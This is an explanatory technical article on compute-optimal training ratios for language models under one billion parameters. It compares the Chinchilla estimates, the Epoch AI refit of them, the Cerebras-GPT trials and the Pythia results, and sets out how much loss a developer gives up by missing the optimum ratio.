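# Compute-optimal training ratios for language models under one billion parameters, and the evidence from overtrained small models

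## What a compute-optimal ratio is and why small models need separate attention

A compute-optimal ratio is the amount of training text per model parameter that gives a language model the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation. The best-known estimate, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues. People often call it the Chinchilla ratio, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team built to test it. A model with 100 million parameters is 700 times smaller than Chinchilla, so the same ratio may or may not suit it. The answer depends on some definitions that are easy to confuse.

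### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. N usually denotes the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats when the same text is used more than once.

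Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. These values are averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. No model reaches zero loss, because text is not perfectly predictable.

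Compute, or C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an earlier study at OpenAI, gave the approximation that nearly everyone now uses. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

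C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^9, or about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took about half a million times as many. The 6ND formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, but the error is small. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail and got totals 3% above 6ND for a 73-million-parameter model and 10% above it for a 305-million-parameter model.

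The tokens-per-parameter ratio depends on whether N, the parameter count, includes embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into vectors of numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues included them, and Kaplan and colleagues did not. The choice hardly matters for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it can change a small model's ratio a good deal even though the training is the same.

### Power laws and the best split

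Both studies describe loss with power laws. A power law is a relation of the form y = ax^b, and its characteristic property is that multiplying x by some factor always multiplies y by the same other factor, wherever one starts. On a plot with logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope b. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a sum of two power laws and a constant:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

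E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A/N^α is the penalty for too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little training text. The fitted value of β is 0.28, so doubling the tokens shrinks the data penalty by about 18%, whether from one billion to two billion or from one trillion to two trillion. Halving the penalty takes about twelve times the text. The formula is called an additive law because model size and data lower the loss independently.

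Now suppose that the compute is fixed, say because a laboratory has a certain number of processors for a certain number of days. Since C ≈ 6ND, more parameters then mean fewer tokens. With the 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs of the example, these are some of the choices:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 8 billion | 320 |
| 50 million | 4 billion | 80 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 20 |
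| 200 million | 1 billion | 5 |

A training run is compute-optimal if no other split of the same compute between model size and training tokens would give a lower loss. At fixed compute, halving the number of parameters doubles the number of training tokens, which quadruples the ratio of tokens to parameters.

The direct way to find that split is to train all the candidates and plot their final loss against model size. This gives an isoFLOP curve, on which every run used the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues made nine of these curves, for budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and each was U-shaped. Models on the left were too small to make use of all the text they saw, and models on the right were too large to learn much from the little text the budget allowed. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the optimal size. This method does not need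 the additive law, but the runs are expensive. Even the smallest of the nine budgets was five times that of the 100-million-parameter example.

The additive law gives the same valley by algebra. Putting D = C/6N into the formula and looking for the lowest loss leads to the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the optimum, moving 1% more of the compute into parameters would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as it raised the data penalty. If α and β are equal, the condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on C, so the same ratio is optimal for every compute budget. If the exponents differ, the best ratio changes with the budget, and a ratio measured on large models could be wrong for small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the exponents are close enough for parameters and tokens to grow in roughly equal proportion. Much of the later argument is about whether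 that holds, and down to what model size.

### Fixed compute and fixed size

The compute-optimal ratio describes how best to divide a given budget, but people often use it to decide how long to train a model of a given size, which is a different question. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between "allocation", the best balance of resources, and "return", the value of adding more.

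Training a model at a ratio above the optimum gives a higher loss than using the same compute to train a larger model on less text.

For a model of fixed size, the additive law has no optimal number of training tokens. Each added token reduces the data penalty B/D^β and no other term grows, so the loss keeps falling toward the size floor, E + A/N^α, which is the lowest loss the formula allows for a model with N parameters however long it trains. The gains shrink and eventually are no longer worth the electricity, but training past 20 tokens per parameter does not make the model worse.

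Training the 100-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens instead of 2 billion takes ten times as much compute, raises the ratio to 200, and lowers the loss. But if 20 is the true optimum, the same 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs could have trained a model of about 316 million parameters on 6.3 billion tokens and reached a lower loss still. Which choice is better depends on whether the user can use the larger model. An engineer who must fit a model into a fixed amount of memory, or make it answer within a second, has already set N, and a ratio well above 20 may be sensible.

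### Overtraining, overfitting and repeated text

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and gives the usual motive, which is that a smaller model costs less each time somebody runs it. A popular model may run billions of times after being trained once. The definition is relative to the optimum, so if the best ratio in some setup were 10 tokens per parameter, a model trained at 20 would be overtrained.

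Overtraining sounds like a fault and is easy to confuse with overfitting, which is one. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of text in general, so its loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on text held back for testing. A model that sees each passage only once has little opportunity to overfit. Gadre and colleagues trained models of 11 to 411 million parameters at up to 640 tokens per parameter. To avoid repeating text, they left out any run that would have needed more than the dataset held.

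Repeating the data is a third, separate issue. A few epochs, or full passes through the dataset, do little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), 300-million-parameter models trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens improved at first and got worse after enough epochs.

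A model can stop improving without being overtrained. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, fitted the losses of models with 23 to 361 million parameters that repeated their data to varying degrees. For a pool of 500 million distinct tokens, their fit puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. That is about 16 tokens per parameter, compared with an optimum of about 25 for fresh text in the same setup (both ratios exclude embedding parameters). In the fit, using more compute than this raises the loss, however it is divided between model size and training tokens. So when a small model stops improving after long training, the cause may be its size or a lack of new text.

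### Why models under one billion parameters matter

Small models are the ones that run on cheap hardware. Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI Factory*, tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters on four Android phones, on the task of picking out named items in a text. The most accurate model that finished within one second had 0.8 billion parameters on a current flagship phone, 360 million on a Galaxy S23 and 135 million on an older OnePlus. No model met that limit on the budget phone, where the fastest took ten seconds. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* describes a 28.9-million-parameter model that writes simple stories at nearly ten tokens a second on a $10 microcontroller.

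Phones can run models with more than a billion parameters. Given four seconds, two of the phones Li and colleagues tested could use a 2-billion-parameter model. PrismML fit a 27-billion-parameter model into 3.9 gigabytes, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro, by storing each weight in little more than one bit (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026). Models under a billion parameters remain in demand mostly because they are faster and run on cheaper devices.

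Small models also matter because researchers use them to predict how large ones will perform. Training a frontier model at several sizes to find the best one is too expensive, so researchers fit a scaling law to small runs and extrapolate. Gadre and colleagues used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs to train models of at most 411 million parameters, and from these predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took 300 times the compute. If small models follow a different law from large ones, such predictions will be wrong, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from their smallest models differed from those based on larger ones.

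There are reasons to expect the compute-optimal ratio to differ somewhat for small models. Embeddings take up a larger share of a small model. Chai and Xiong report 53% for their 23-million-parameter model and 15% for their 361-million-parameter one (both sizes exclude embeddings). Small models may also get too few training steps. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, a 10-million-parameter model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after fewer than 400 weight updates. Small models are also more sensitive to training settings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that better choices of batch size and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) lowered the loss considerably for small runs but only slightly for large ones.

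Researchers disagree about the ratio. Kaplan and colleagues held that the best ratio falls as the budget grows, which would mean that small models need relatively more text than large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues held that it stays roughly constant, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, defend 20 to 1 as a durable guide. Porian and colleagues trace most of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and ran its small experiments, as do Pearce and Song (2024) in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Others accept a constant ratio but dispute the number. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, puts it well below 20. The dispute matters somewhat less to developers who overtrain on purpose, because they choose the size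 of the model before they start.

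## What the Hoffmann results predict below one billion parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways, using more than 400 training runs. The three estimates are fairly close for models between about 250 million and one billion parameters. Below that range the study has little direct evidence, so the predicted ratio depends on which formula is extrapolated, and the one most people use contained a fitting error.

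### Three estimates from one pool of runs

For the envelope method, Hoffmann et al. trained models ranging from 70 million to a little over 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. In each run the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve that ended with the run. A model halfway through a long run still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ends at that point. Schedules more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the final loss.

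The team then plotted the loss of every run against the compute it had used so far. At 1,500 levels of compute they noted the run with the lowest loss, its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. These points trace the lower edge, or envelope, of all the curves, and each lay in the last 15% of its run. The best model size N grew with compute C roughly as a power law, N ∝ C^a, with a = 0.50, and the best number of tokens D followed D ∝ C^b, with b = 0.50.

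These exponents determine whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. Since N × D is proportional to C, b equals 1 − a, and the ratio scales as C^(1−2a). If a is one half, the same ratio is best at every budget. If a is above one half, small models need more tokens per parameter than large ones, and if a is below one half, they need fewer.

The isoFLOP method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each of nine fixed budgets, gave a = 0.49. When Hoffmann and colleagues refitted random subsets of the runs, the middle 80% of estimates fell between 0.462 and 0.534, a range that includes one half. Using four budgets on each of two other datasets, they got 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for source code. The method is slightly biased because a parabola fitted to an asymmetric loss curve misplaces the minimum even when the data are noiseless, as Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed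 in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*.

The parametric method fits the additive law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of both sets of runs at once. This form has some theoretical support, with α = 1/2 for the size penalty in simple two-layer networks. The data penalty arises because training stops after a finite number of steps, and β = 1/2 is a standard rate for that kind of optimisation. The fitted values of α and β were lower, about 0.34 and 0.28, so the loss of real models falls more slowly than at these idealised rates. In this law a = β/(α + β), and the published value was 0.46.

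These are the numbers of tokens that the paper gives as optimal for the two smallest models in its tables, with the ratio in brackets:

| Method | 400 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 8.0 billion (20) | 20.2 billion (20) |
| IsoFLOP | 7.7 billion (19) | 20.0 billion (20) |
| Parametric | 9.2 billion (23) | 27.1 billion (27) |

The envelope and isoFLOP methods give almost identical optimal token counts. The parametric method's count is 15 to 20% higher at 400 million parameters and about a third higher at one billion, and the gap keeps widening with size. At 67 billion parameters, close to the size of Chinchilla, the parametric method gives 4.1 trillion tokens, or about 61 per parameter, and the envelope method gives 1.5 trillion. Hoffmann et al. trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion.

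### How much of the sub-billion range the runs cover

The paper's abstract gives a range of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters for its models. Its appendix lists 50 sizes, starting at 44 million, and 24 of them are below one billion. Although 34 of the 50 are above 500 million, a model of 100 or 300 million parameters is well within the range of sizes studied.

Finding the optimum directly also requires runs on both sides of it, and for the smallest models the study seems to have had runs only above it. According to the paper, training lengths ranged from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A 100-million-parameter model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after 2 billion tokens, so even the shortest run would have taken it to 50. The isoFLOP runs have the same gap. The lowest of their nine compute budgets was 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, for which the optimal model, at about 19 tokens per parameter, has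 roughly 230 million parameters. With the same budget, a 100-million-parameter model would see 10 billion tokens, or 100 per parameter.

Hoffmann et al. measured an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for models with roughly 250 million to one billion parameters. They also trained models with 44 million to 250 million parameters, but apparently all on well over 20 tokens per parameter, so the optimum in that range has to come from a fitted line or formula. They trained no models below 44 million parameters.

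Besides Chinchilla, the paper reports one head-to-head test of its prediction, at 10^21 FLOPs. A 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the optimal size under the envelope method, reached a lower loss than a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the optimal size under Kaplan and colleagues' work. The paper includes no such test below one billion parameters.

### The paper's own warnings about low compute

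Hoffmann and colleagues point out two problems that bear directly on small models.

The additive law fits low-compute runs badly, with a larger gap between predicted and actual loss at or below 10^21 FLOPs than above it. Hoffmann et al. fitted the law with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so outliers have less influence on the curve. In practice, the procedure treated the low-compute runs as outliers. The team preferred this because looser settings made the law fit those runs closely but predict the high-compute runs poorly. That choice makes sense for planning a 70-billion-parameter model, but it is unhelpful for small models. The optimal run for one billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, so every compute-optimal run for a smaller model falls in the region to which the fit gave less weight.

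The other problem is that the relation between compute and best model size was not quite straight on logarithmic axes. Hoffmann et al. fitted separate lines to the low-, middle- and high-compute thirds of the envelope and got different slopes, so projections from the smallest models came out differently. They were mainly interested in the high-compute end, where the best size grew more slowly than the straight line and the optimal large model might therefore be smaller than they had estimated. If the relation bends the same way at the low-compute end, extending a straight line downwards also overstates the best size there, and very small models would need somewhat more than 20 tokens per parameter.

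It is hard to say how much of the curvature comes from small models themselves and how much from the way the team trained them. They varied model size and training length and took most other settings from earlier work and rules of thumb. The peak learning rate, for example, was 2 × 10^-4 for the smallest models and 1.25 × 10^-4 for the largest. Porian and colleagues found that small runs gain most from careful tuning, so inadequate tuning may explain some of the poor fit at low compute.

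### The Epoch AI refit

The parametric estimate disagreed with the others. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found out why by trying to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs from a scatter plot in the Hoffmann paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs, all at around 10^19 FLOPs, in which large models had seen fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute.

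The best fit to the remaining 240 runs was clearly different from the published one, and there were two errors behind the difference.

Rounding accounts for most of the published law's poor fit to the recovered runs. The paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. The formula raises the number of training tokens, D, to that power, so even a small rounding error matters when D is large. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data penalty about 13% too large.

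The other error was in the optimiser, the routine that searches for the best coefficients and stops when further steps no longer improve the result noticeably. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all the runs when they should have summed them, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The routine therefore stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the study's lead authors later confirmed. This worsened the fit less than the rounding did, but the effect was still significant, and it is why the parametric method gave much higher token counts than the other two methods at large model sizes.

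The same fault explains the paper's oddly narrow interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team had estimated the uncertainty by refitting resampled data many times, but each refit also stopped early, near its starting point, so the results hardly varied.

With the rounding undone, the original coefficients are

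L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849,

and the refit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Of the two exponents, only β, the one for data, changes substantially. Doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the data penalty under the refit, compared with 18% under the original. Halving the penalty takes between six and seven times as many tokens under the refit, compared with about twelve times under the original's rounded coefficients. The refit also has a higher E, so it predicts that loss can improve less in total but approaches its minimum with less data.

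The refit also has weaknesses. It uses only part of the original data, extracted from a figure, and any flaws in how the small models were trained affect it too. But it fits the recovered runs better than even the unrounded original fit does, by a margin too large to be chance, and it makes the parametric method agree with the other two.

Many people had already used the original coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues list several examples, including some of Epoch AI's own research and TeenyTinyLlama, a small open-source language model whose developers used the coefficients to choose its size and training time.

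### Working out the optimum at 10 million, 100 million and one billion

Solving the compute-optimal condition, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, for D takes two steps. Rearranging gives

D^β = (βB/αA) × N^α,

and raising both sides to the power 1/β gives the optimal number of tokens for a model of size N:

D* = (βB/αA)^(1/β) × N^(α/β).

Dividing the optimal token count by N gives a tokens-per-parameter ratio equal to a constant times N^(α/β − 1). The ratio rises with model size when α is larger than β, as in the original fit, and falls when α is smaller, as in the refit.

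For a model with 100 million parameters, the original coefficients predict an optimum of 1.88 billion training tokens, or about 19 per parameter. With these coefficients, βB is 0.2849 × 410.7 = 117.0 and αA is 0.3392 × 406.4 = 137.9. Their quotient is 0.849, which gives 0.562 when raised to the power 1/0.2849. The exponent α/β is 1.191, and 10^8 to that power is about 3.35 × 10^9. Multiplying this by 0.562 gives the 1.88 billion tokens.

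With the refit, the quotient is 4.55, and raising it to the power 1/0.3658 gives 62.9. The exponent α/β is now 0.951, and 10^8 to that power is about 4.04 × 10^7. Multiplying the two results gives 2.54 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter.

The table below repeats the calculation for the three sizes and adds the envelope and isoFLOP estimates, extended downwards along the lines in the paper's tables. The last row uses Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients for all 245 runs, including the five they had set aside.

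| Estimate | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope line | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| IsoFLOP line | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| Original law, rounded as printed | 16 | 27 | 44 |
| Original law, unrounded | 12 | 19 | 29 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 28 | 25 | 23 |
| Refit, all 245 runs | 59 | 34 | 20 |

The rounding alone has a large effect. For a one-billion-parameter model, the formula with the rounded coefficients from the body of the paper gives 44 tokens per parameter, more than twice what the envelope and isoFLOP methods give.

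Even the unrounded coefficients do not exactly reproduce the paper's table. They give 29.2 billion tokens at one billion parameters, compared with 27.1 billion in the table, and 9.8 billion tokens at 400 million parameters, compared with 9.2 billion. The table probably comes from a slightly different version of the fit. The 6 to 8% gap is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Whether the ratio really drifts with size

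The original law predicts that a 10-million-parameter model needs less than half as many tokens per parameter as a one-billion-parameter model, while the refit predicts that it needs about a quarter more than the larger model. The data do not show which prediction is right.

The refit gives a = 0.5126 with a standard error of 0.018. A constant ratio corresponds to a = 0.5, which is only 0.7 standard errors away, so the fall from 28 to 23 could easily be noise. If the ratio at one billion parameters is fixed at 23, varying a by up to one standard error in either direction gives a ratio at 10 million parameters between about 21 and 39.

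The original law's value of 0.454, by contrast, lies about two and a half of the refit's standard errors below 0.5, so sampling error of that size would not easily explain the gap. Its drift can be disregarded because the optimiser had not converged. When the optimiser runs to convergence on most of the same data, the drift reverses slightly.

Including the five extreme runs raises β from 0.366 to 0.452, triples its standard error, and raises the ratio at 10 million parameters from 28 to 59. Czech and colleagues, who were checking fitting software rather than studying small models, fitted the law to 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs, and got an α of 0.351 and a β of 0.459. By the formula, those values give about 57, 33 and 19 tokens per parameter at the three sizes. These ratios are almost identical to those from the fit that includes the five extreme runs, so the same few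 undertrained large models may well be responsible for both. Czech and colleagues' fit may therefore not be independent evidence that small models need far more text, although the curvature in the original paper also hints that they do.

The trend also depends on how parameters are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that for all 50 models in Hoffmann's appendix, the reported parameter count is higher than the standard formula gives for the listed architecture, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the refit with three versions of the counts. Each time, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, with wide uncertainty.

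They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor raised or lowered the ratio but did not change its trend with model size. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did change the trend, because a fixed number is a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a large one. With shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Since β was near 0.37, the ratio could either fall or rise steeply with model size.

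Embeddings act much like such a shift. Hoffmann's models had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and the embedding table holds one vector for each. That table accounts for 16.5 million parameters, or 37% of the total, in the 44-million-parameter model and about 6% in the 1.02-billion-parameter model. The refit's optimum for the 44-million-parameter model is about 26 tokens per parameter with embeddings included, or about 42 for the same training run without them. Anyone who applies either set of coefficients to a small model has to count its parameters the way Hoffmann's team did.

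At 10 million parameters the extrapolation becomes doubtful for other reasons as well. With the same vocabulary and vectors of length 256, the embedding table would use 8.2 million of those parameters, which is quite unlike any model in the data behind the fits. The two laws also differ more in the loss they predict. For a 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens, the original predicts 3.40 nats and the refit 3.44. For a 10-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, they predict 5.18 and 5.51, a gap eight times as large.

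A scaling law of the same form as Hoffmann's can still hold below one billion parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recovered one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, but only after they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each scale. They could not estimate it reliably with 16 or fewer combinations.

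## Tests near 20 tokens per parameter and the cost of missing the optimum

Extrapolating the Hoffmann results to 100 million parameters gives between 18 and 34 tokens per parameter, depending on the fit. Cerebras Systems, an AI chip maker, tested the ratio directly at about that size. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven open models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and trial runs that varied the ratio for the three smallest. These trials are the best direct evidence that the ratio carries over to small models.

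### Trial runs at 111, 256 and 590 million parameters

Dey and colleagues trained models of the three sizes for different lengths around 20 tokens per parameter, and looked most closely at the range from 15 to 50. Longer runs use more compute, so the longest run of a given model has the lowest loss whatever the best ratio is. To correct for this, the team compared each run with a reference curve. The curve gives the loss that their main models, all trained at about 20 tokens per parameter, reach with a given amount of compute C:

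L = (C / (5.984 × 10^22))^−0.0737 + 0.5066.

If a 111-million-parameter model trained at 40 tokens per parameter reached a clearly lower loss than a larger model trained at 20 with the same compute, 20 would be too low.

For each of the three sizes, the best result came between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, and the losses were nearly level from 20 to 40. Most of the differences in the trials were no bigger than the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed, which has a standard deviation of about 0.35% of the loss.

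This result supports the 20-to-1 rule because the Cerebras team found nearly the same ratio as DeepMind using different text (the Pile, which combines 22 public sources) and a different vocabulary. They also found it at 111 million parameters, well below the roughly 250 million where Hoffmann's direct evidence stops.

But the trials are less sensitive than they look. At the scale of the 111-million-parameter model, the reference curve falls by about 4% for every doubling of compute, so comparing 20 with 40 tokens per parameter means looking for a difference of a fraction of a percent between two drops of about 4% each. The main models scatter around the curve by 0.66%, so its slope is not known that precisely.

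The learning-rate warm-up may also have pushed the best ratio up. In the main runs, the learning rate climbed to its peak over the first 375 million tokens, whatever the model's size. That was 17% of training for the 111-million-parameter model and less than 0.2% for the largest. If the trials used the same warm-up, it took up an even larger share of the shortest runs and may have made their results worse than necessary.

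The parameter counts include embeddings, which make up 40 million of the 111 million parameters in the smallest model. Without them, its best range of 20 to 30 tokens per parameter becomes 31 to 47.

### The comparison with Pythia

Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, was useful to the Cerebras team because every model trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens of the Pile. The ratio therefore ranged from 25 tokens per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model to more than 4,000 for the 70-million-parameter model.

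Dey and colleagues also had an estimate of how much loss a wrong ratio should cost. They read points off Hoffmann's published isoFLOP curves at three compute budgets, fitted a formula, and checked it against a fourth. In the formula, the percentage increase in loss depends only on the ratio:

increase = 0.575% × (ln k)²,

where k is the factor by which the ratio differs from 20. The table compares this with the gap between each Pythia model and the Cerebras reference curve, worked out from the losses and FLOPs that the team reports.

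| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Above the reference curve | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,284 | 2.504 | 22% | 17% |
| 410 million | 731 | 1.971 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 billion | 300 | 1.845 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 107 | 1.720 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 12 billion | 25 | 1.582 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

A formula derived from DeepMind's private text predicts results on the Pile fairly well, except for the smallest model, which is very far from the optimum. This suggests that the isoFLOP curves have a similar shape around their minimum for the two datasets.

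The 410-million-parameter Pythia model and the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model each took about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOPs to train. The Cerebras model reached a loss of 1.834, compared with 1.971 for Pythia, and averaged 46% on seven language and reasoning tests, compared with 42% for Pythia.

The comparison gives little information about exactly where the optimum lies for small models, because every Pythia model up to one billion parameters trained on at least 300 tokens per parameter. It shows that 300 is too many for the best use of compute, but not whether 20 or 40 is better. Pythia also differs from Cerebras-GPT in its vocabulary, position encoding and layer arrangement, and Dey and colleagues corrected the losses only for the vocabulary.

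The small Pythia models still perform well for their size. The 410-million-parameter model has a lower loss than the 590-million-parameter Cerebras model (1.971 compared with 2.181) because its training used about 18 times the compute.

### How flat the optimum is

The scaling law refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues shows why the trials found such a flat stretch in the loss. For a 100-million-parameter model, it predicts an optimum of about 25 tokens per parameter, or 2.54 billion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. The predicted loss is 3.369 nats, of which 1.817 is irreducible, 0.796 is due to limited model size and 0.756 is due to limited data.

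Doubling the ratio at fixed compute keeps the product of N and D the same, so the model shrinks by a factor of √2, to 71 million parameters, and the tokens grow by √2, to 3.6 billion. The size penalty rises by 0.102 to 0.897 and the data penalty falls by 0.090 to 0.666, so the loss is only 0.012 nats higher, or 0.35%.

The table repeats this for larger misses in both directions. The last column gives the share of compute that an optimally split run could have saved while reaching the same loss. Czech and colleagues use this share, which they call deadweight compute loss, to measure misallocation.

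| Ratio compared with the optimum | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Loss | Increase in loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.5 | 316 million | 3.503 | 4.0% | 37% |
| One quarter | 6 | 200 million | 3.417 | 1.4% | 16% |
| Half | 13 | 141 million | 3.381 | 0.35% | 4% |
| Optimal | 25 | 100 million | 3.369 | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 51 | 71 million | 3.381 | 0.35% | 4% |
| Four times | 102 | 50 million | 3.417 | 1.4% | 16% |
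| Ten times | 254 | 32 million | 3.501 | 3.9% | 37% |

Because the two penalties balance at the optimum, the cost of a small miss depends only on the curvature of the valley, and it grows with the square of the miss on a logarithmic scale. For the 100-million-parameter model it is close to

increase = 0.73% × (ln k)²,

where k is now the factor by which the ratio misses the optimum of 25. A fourfold miss is two doublings, and it costs four times as much as one doubling.

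This has the same form as the Cerebras formula, with a somewhat larger coefficient. The Cerebras formula gives a penalty of 0.28% for a doubling of the ratio and 3% for a tenfold miss at every model size. Under the refit, the penalty is larger for smaller models, and doubling the ratio gives about 0.5% at 10 million parameters and 0.2% at one billion.

Using a different fit changes the location of the optimum more than it changes how much the loss rises when a developer misses it. The fit that Czech and colleagues made to Hoffmann's runs below 10^21 FLOPs puts the optimum for a 100-million-parameter model at 33 tokens per parameter, and doubling that ratio at the same compute raises the loss by 0.4%. If that fit is right, a developer who uses the same compute to train at 20 tokens per parameter ends up with a loss about 0.2% higher than necessary.

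All these figures are for fixed compute. If the developer instead trains the same 100-million-parameter model on twice as many tokens, which doubles the compute, the refit predicts a 5% lower loss.

### How precisely an experiment can locate the optimum

Random variation between runs is 0.35%, about as large as the penalty for doubling or halving the optimal ratio. Single runs at the optimal ratio and at twice that ratio would therefore rank in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Separating the two ratios by two standard errors takes eight runs at each.

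Fitting a curve to runs at several ratios is more efficient, but only if the runs cover a wide range. Suppose a team trains five models with the same compute, at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the optimal ratio. With noise of 0.35% per run and the curvature above, the lowest point of a fitted parabola has a standard error of about 11%, so the team can expect to locate the optimum to within about 25%. If the five runs instead cover only 15 to 50 tokens per parameter, the curvature is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, and the team might find no minimum.

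More runs reduce random noise but not the bias from settings that suit some model sizes better than others. In the five-run example, the largest model has four times as many parameters as the smallest. If poor settings add 1% to the loss of the largest model, nothing to the loss of the smallest and intermediate amounts in between, the apparent optimum moves towards smaller models and its ratio of tokens per parameter rises by about 28%.

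Other training choices often change the loss by about that much. Dey and colleagues retrained five of their models with a method called maximal update parameterization, which rescales the starting weights and learning rates according to the width of the model. The loss fell by 0.8% at 111 million parameters, rose by 0.4% at 256 million and fell by 1.2% at 590 million. They also found that shuffling the whole dataset, instead of shuffling groups of neighbouring documents, lowered the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%.

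A careful study of small models can probably locate the optimum to within a factor of about 1.5. If the true value is 25 tokens per parameter, the estimate would fall between 17 and 38. The Cerebras trials fit this range but could not determine whether the best ratio is 20 or 30. The difference matters very little, since missing the optimum by a factor of 1.5 raises the loss by about 0.12%.

### Errors in counting and curve fitting

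Much of the remaining confidence in the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Hoffmann data, and several recent papers examine how reliable the analysis of those data is.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained no new models and changed only the parameter counts of Hoffmann's models, which range from 44 million to 16 billion. They also added random noise to the counts, which widened the uncertainty and raised the estimated ratio but left it roughly constant across compute budgets. When they instead made small models seem smaller and large ones larger, the estimated ratio changed with the compute budget.

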